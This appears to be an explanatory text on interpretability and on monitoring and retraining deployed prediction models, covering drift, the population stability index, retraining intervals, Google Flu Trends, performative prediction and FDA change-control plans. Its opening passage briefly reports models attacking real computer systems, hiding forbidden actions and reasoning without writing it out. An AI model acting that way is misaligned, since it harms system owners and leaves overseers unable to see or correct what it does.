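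Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, which has proven difficult, and now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

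One reason to study a model's internals is that people can learn less than before from what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers also need to explain incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which often depends on finding out what influenced the model when it acted.

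Tools that translate a model's activations into words have made more progress. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary. Anthropic already uses activation-to-text tools in monitoring deployed models, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team also continues to study how models generalise in order to anticipate how training will affect their behaviour.

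## Monitoring a model in use and deciding when to retrain it

Nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's internals how well it will perform on next year's data, so an organisation that uses a model has to keep measuring its performance. When performance drops, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. But retraining costs money and can make the model worse, especially if people have been acting on its predictions.

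### Gradual, sudden and seasonal drift

Drift is distribution shift over time. It is gradual when a hospital's patients slowly get older, sudden when an epidemic arrives, and seasonal when the same change returns every year.

In an early study of how models age, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of model (penalised linear regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks) on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and compared its squared error at a later date with its error at the time of training. Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, even though the researchers had left out datasets where the outcome changed abruptly. That figure counts slow and fast declines alike,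 so it doesn't show how much accuracy a typical model lost.

Some models got steadily worse, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed quickly. For some models, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. The error of some flight and hospital models rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even though they predicted delays less than an hour ahead and the outcomes had no obvious seasonal pattern.

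Training on only part of a year can make a model's seasonal errors worse. A neural network trained on three months of weather had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. Such a model might look obsolete in July and be accurate again by January, so a builder who sees its error rise should compare it with the error in the same month of earlier years.

### What to watch before outcomes arrive

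A hospital that predicts admissions learns the outcomes within a day or so. While a lender waits to learn who repays, it can monitor the inputs, the share of missing values and the model's predictions. It can also monitor early signs of default, such as missed first payments, though these are only a proxy.

A common summary of how far an input has moved is the population stability index. The builder divides the input into groups and computes

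PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p),

where p is a group's share of the training data and q is its share of the new data. Take the earlier shift from 80% young and 20% old people to an even split. The young contribute (0.5 − 0.8) · ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.14 and the old contribute (0.5 − 0.2) · ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.27, for a total of about 0.42. By convention, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates a moderate change and a higher value a large one.

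Like other comparisons of inputs, the index doesn't detect a change in how inputs relate to the outcome. If the mix stayed at 80/20 but the model's error rate for old people doubled, the index would still be zero. Computing the index for the model's predictions doesn't solve this, because an unchanged model gives the same predictions for the same inputs.

Small samples also cause false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, an index with ten groups averages about 9/n for n new records, assuming the training set is much larger. With 50 new records, that is 0.18, which counts as a moderate change.

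A large index may also be a poor guide to when to retrain. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on two years of emergency visits to a general hospital in Western Australia to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then tested the model on the next six years. The index for the patient's presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, so an alarm based on it would have sounded almost constantly. Yet in 2018 the original model did about as well as retrained versions, and the large differences appeared only after 2020.

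The index is more useful when we know which inputs the model relies on, because a large change in an input that the model barely uses would matter much less. The two inputs that drifted most were the third and fifth most important to the model, and the researchers think this drift partly explains the model's decline.

### How fast a hospital model decays

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the same team (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured decay in more detail at Perth Children's Hospital. They simulated five years of use on records of 409,307 emergency visits. For each day, they added up the patients' predicted probabilities of admission and compared the total with the number of patients the hospital admitted, which averaged about 38 a day. The table shows the results for some of the ten retraining schedules they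 tried.

| Retraining | AUC | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining. Without retraining, the daily error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 beds in 2024, more than a quarter of all admissions, while the AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. If doctors start admitting more patients of every kind, all the predictions become too low, but the AUC can stay the same because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

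The general hospital's results show the same problem. Over six years, the original model's average AUC was 0.875, higher than its initial 0.860, but its daily estimates of beds had become much less accurate. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have concluded that the model was improving. Anyone who uses the predicted probabilities themselves, rather than only using them to rank people, should also compare the average prediction with the average outcome.

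Both studies are simulations at single hospitals during the pandemic, and most of the decline came after COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia in early 2022. The results might have favoured less frequent retraining in a more stable period.

In industry, a model can become outdated much sooner. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) used boosted trees to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. Models that were never retrained averaged about 66% accuracy over the test periods. Retraining five or six times, at the best possible times, raised the average to 83%.

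### Working out a retraining interval

Suppose each retraining costs R, including the staff time to check the new model, and each month of age adds k to the monthly cost of errors. If the builder retrains every T months, the extra errors in one cycle cost kT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height kT. The average monthly cost is therefore

R/T + kT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −R/T² + k/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

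T = √(2R/k).

With R = $20,000 and k = $2,500, the builder should retrain every four months.

| Retrain every | Retraining cost per month | Extra errors per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20,000 | $1,250 | $21,250 |
| 2 months | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 4 months | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 8 months | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 12 months | $1,667 | $15,000 | $16,667 |

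A rough estimate of k is good enough. If the builder's estimate is off by a factor of four, she will retrain twice or half as often as she should and pay 25% more than necessary. She can estimate k by training a model on old data and testing it on data from each later month. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the model makes 50,000 decisions a month and each error costs $50, then k is $2,500.

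The formula assumes that errors grow steadily and that retraining brings them back to their starting level. When errors grow unevenly, the builder can instead compare retraining strategies on past data. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) sets out a table of what retraining or keeping the model would have cost in each period, which the builder can use to calculate the cost of any strategy.

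### Schedules, alarms and continuous updates

A drift alarm triggers retraining when a statistical test finds a change, so it can react to a sudden shift before the next scheduled date. But the test doesn't account for the cost of retraining. Regol and colleagues compared several approaches on seven datasets. Their method uses a simple regression to forecast the accuracy of the current model and possible future ones, and retrains if doing so would lower a cautious estimate of the total cost.

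The table gives the results for electricity prices. Getting every prediction in one period wrong has a cost of 1. Each retraining costs 0.9 in the expensive case and 0.1 in the cheap one.

| | Expensive: updates | Expensive: total cost | Cheap: updates | Cheap: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Forecast of costs | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
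| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm triggered retraining once on average in both cases, which was too often when retraining was expensive and too rarely when it was cheap. The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, though its lead was tiny on some of them.

A fixed schedule suits a model that gets worse gradually, particularly if experts have to plan time to check each new version. An alarm is more useful where long stable periods end in sudden changes. It should measure the model's errors if outcomes arrive quickly enough. The two can also be combined. Williams and colleagues suggest retraining the children's hospital model whenever its bed error crosses a set limit, and perhaps at least monthly.

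Continuous updating makes sense when outcomes arrive quickly and each update takes few resources. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues for medical systems that learn from new data in real time. However, a faulty data feed can damage such a model before anyone notices. Vela and colleagues add that automatic updates can make a network forget what it learned earlier, and that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid them. A builder can reduce the risk by testing each update on recent cases and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

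### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a model that needed more frequent updates. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In the 2007–2008 test data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The service then failed to predict the 2009 swine flu outbreak.

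Google replaced the model that September, as *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes, but then kept the new version until August 2013. Between August 2011 and September 2013, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Part of the problem was that news reports prompted healthy people to search for flu. Google had also begun to suggest related searches, which changed what people looked up. Google revised the model again in 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

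A very simple rule would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) predicted that each week's share of visits that were for flu would equal the latest official figure, from the week before. From 2007 to 2015, this rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Officials later revised their figures, but the rule was also more accurate when the researchers used the figures available at the time (0.27 against 0.42).

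Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested what regular refitting would have achieved. They kept Google's estimates but added a correction that they refitted every week. The correction combined official figures for the previous three weeks with Google's estimates for the current week and the three before. It reduced the average squared error by 44% over four ordinary seasons and by 80% in 2012/13. Google's squared error in 2012/13 had been more than ten times as large as in any other season, so even the corrected estimates would have been poor.

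The searches did contain useful information. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that constantly updated how it estimated current flu levels from searches and past flu levels. Including Google's estimates made its errors 16.0% to 52.7% smaller than those of a similar model that used only past flu levels. Google's main mistake was therefore to leave the relation between searches and flu unchanged for years, even though weekly official figures could have corrected it.

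### When new data don't help

Retraining on recent cases replaces errors due to age with errors due to a small sample. For a linear regression, estimating p weights from n cases adds roughly

σ² · p / n

to the average squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. Suppose the model has 20 weights and drift has added 0.1σ² to its error. Retraining on new cases alone then pays only if there are more than about 200 of them. If the builder changes just the constant term, 20 cases would add only 0.05σ², but this corrects only predictions that are too high or too low by the same amount for everyone.

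Keeping old cases in the training data makes the sample larger but also preserves outdated patterns. The general hospital in Western Australia retrained on all its past data, and its bed error still grew over the six years. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes a model trained on only 210 cases. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose from 0.088 in cross-validation to 0.326 on patients from 2024. Predicting 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25. Adjusting the probabilities to match the new outcomes lowered the score to 0.207, still far worse than in cross-validation. The paper attributes the decline to both changes in antibiotic resistance and the small sample. More frequent retraining would help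 only with the changes in resistance.

More data can't correct a badly chosen target either. The algorithm that predicted patients' health costs would still have favoured people with better access to care if its owners had retrained it every week. If an important input is missing, retraining may improve the average prediction, but the model still can't identify which people the missing input affects. *External Validity*, an essay on why models fail after launch, concludes that collecting new data and retraining works only in a minority of cases, but it gives no count. The hospital and flu studies show retraining can help a great deal when the target is well chosen and the inputs remain informative.

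### Predictions that change later data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. This can happen when people game a score, but it can also happen without dishonesty. For example, if a video site predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it shows the video more prominently, and people watch it for longer. The data used to retrain the model then partly reflect the model's own effects. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged.

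Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the video example to analyse when retraining reaches such a point. In the simplest version, watch time is s + β · prediction, where s depends on the video's quality and β is the strength of the model's influence. Each retraining gives

new prediction = s + β · old prediction.

Suppose s is 10 minutes, β is 0.5 and the first prediction is 10 minutes. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5 minutes, and later ones settle at s/(1 − β) = 20 minutes. The final prediction is accurate, but half of the watch time comes from the site's promotion. If β is 1.2 instead, the predictions go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 minutes and keep growing.

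Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth, however strong the influence is. With a penalty of strength δ, each new prediction is divided by 1 + δ. If β is 1.2 and δ is 2.4, the prediction for this video settles at about 4.5 minutes, and the prediction for a video of half the quality settles at half that. These predictions rank the videos correctly but are much too low, since people would watch the first video for about 15 minutes.

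The result about order holds only if the model influences all videos equally. Without a penalty, a video with s = 8 and β = 0.6 settles at 20 minutes, as does the better video with s = 10 and β = 0.5. A site can estimate the influence from three successive versions of the model. In the example, the prediction rises by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, and dividing the second rise by the first gives β = 0.5. This doesn't work if viewers' tastes are changing at the same time.

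When predictions strongly influence the data in more complicated ways, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). The same concern applies to language models trained on text generated by earlier models. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, cites a proof that retraining such generative models converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

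In a hospital, this feedback can kill patients. Suppose 20% of patients with a warning sign would die without extra treatment, and the treatment halves that risk. Doctors give it to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 15%. The first model correctly predicts 20%, so the doctors treat these patients, and 10% die. A model retrained on those records predicts 10%, so the doctors stop the extra treatment and the death rate returns to 20%. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data arose in the same way, except that the doctors had acted on their own judgement instead of a model's prediction.

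Monitoring can encourage this mistake. In the example, the first model predicted that 20% of patients would die and only 10% did, so it seems to overestimate the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model can look wrong because its predictions helped doctors prevent deaths. Conversely, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients may die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients by risk may mean it is helping them.

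*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) estimated the size of these effects by simulating model use on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the model and how well treatment worked. They set the model to flag 90% of the patients who died, then measured specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged. Retraining the model once lowered specificity by between 9% and 39%. Training a mortality model after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury lowered specificity by between 8% and 15%. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every setting.

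Family doctors in Scotland can already see a score that predicts a patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a difficulty in developing the score's replacement, because doctors may have acted on the earlier scores. Hospitals should record which predictions doctors saw and what they did next, so that whoever retrains the model can distinguish patients who were never at high risk from those whose treatment prevented an emergency admission.

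### US rules on updating medical devices

In the United States, changing an AI medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes frequent retraining expensive. The FDA now lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. It issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and a new version in August 2025.

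The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each. The guidance covers all three main routes to market, from the one for devices similar to existing ones to the one with the strictest review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also explains when a change still requires a new application. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

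For a sepsis model, for example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain every three months with the same inputs and release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on recent patients from several hospitals. Such a plan lowers R, the cost of an update in the interval formula. If R fell from $20,000 to $5,000, the cheapest interval would shrink from four months to two. But the manufacturer has to foresee the changes, so a plan is less helpful after a sudden shift that calls for a different target or a new input. A plan that judges updates only by recorded outcomes could also approve a model that has learned from the effects of its predecessor.

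### Do readable or causal models last longer?

There is some evidence that simple models can age better. Vela and colleagues found that a linear regression stayed accurate on a dataset where a neural network failed after about a year. But this is one example, and they don't report that linear models aged better overall. Neural networks may be at a disadvantage because developers choose when to stop training them by checking held-out data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) points out that none of those data can come from the period when people will use the model.

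The flu rule is stronger evidence for simplicity. It is completely readable and never needs retraining, because it receives a new official figure every week. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite tests of a rule that predicts a customer will buy again if she has bought something in the last nine months. The rule was wrong for 23% of an airline's customers and 17% of a clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a more complex statistical model. The two did equally well for an online music shop. These rules rely on recent information, but an opaque model can too, as did the random forest that corrected Google's estimates using recent official figures.

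A model's weights can be easy to read and still change when the model is refitted. When Vela and colleagues repeatedly refitted a linear model of hospital waiting times on three-month periods, the effects of patients' age and sex were sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes absent. Someone who read only one version could easily have mistaken a temporary pattern for a lasting one.

Readable models may still take less time and money to repair. An expert can see which term has become wrong and change it, as with the asthma term, without collecting enough data to refit the whole model. However, none of these studies measured how much time or money readability saved. Some repairs, such as shifting all the predictions up or down, are just as easy with opaque models.

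The decay studies didn't test models restricted to causal inputs, so they can't show whether such models need less retraining. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks, dropping the other inputs made models less accurate in new domains, which gives little reason to expect an advantage over time. Causal knowledge matters more once a model starts to affect its own data. To retrain the hospital model safely, the builder has to estimate how many of the treated patients would have died without treatment, which survival records alone don't show.
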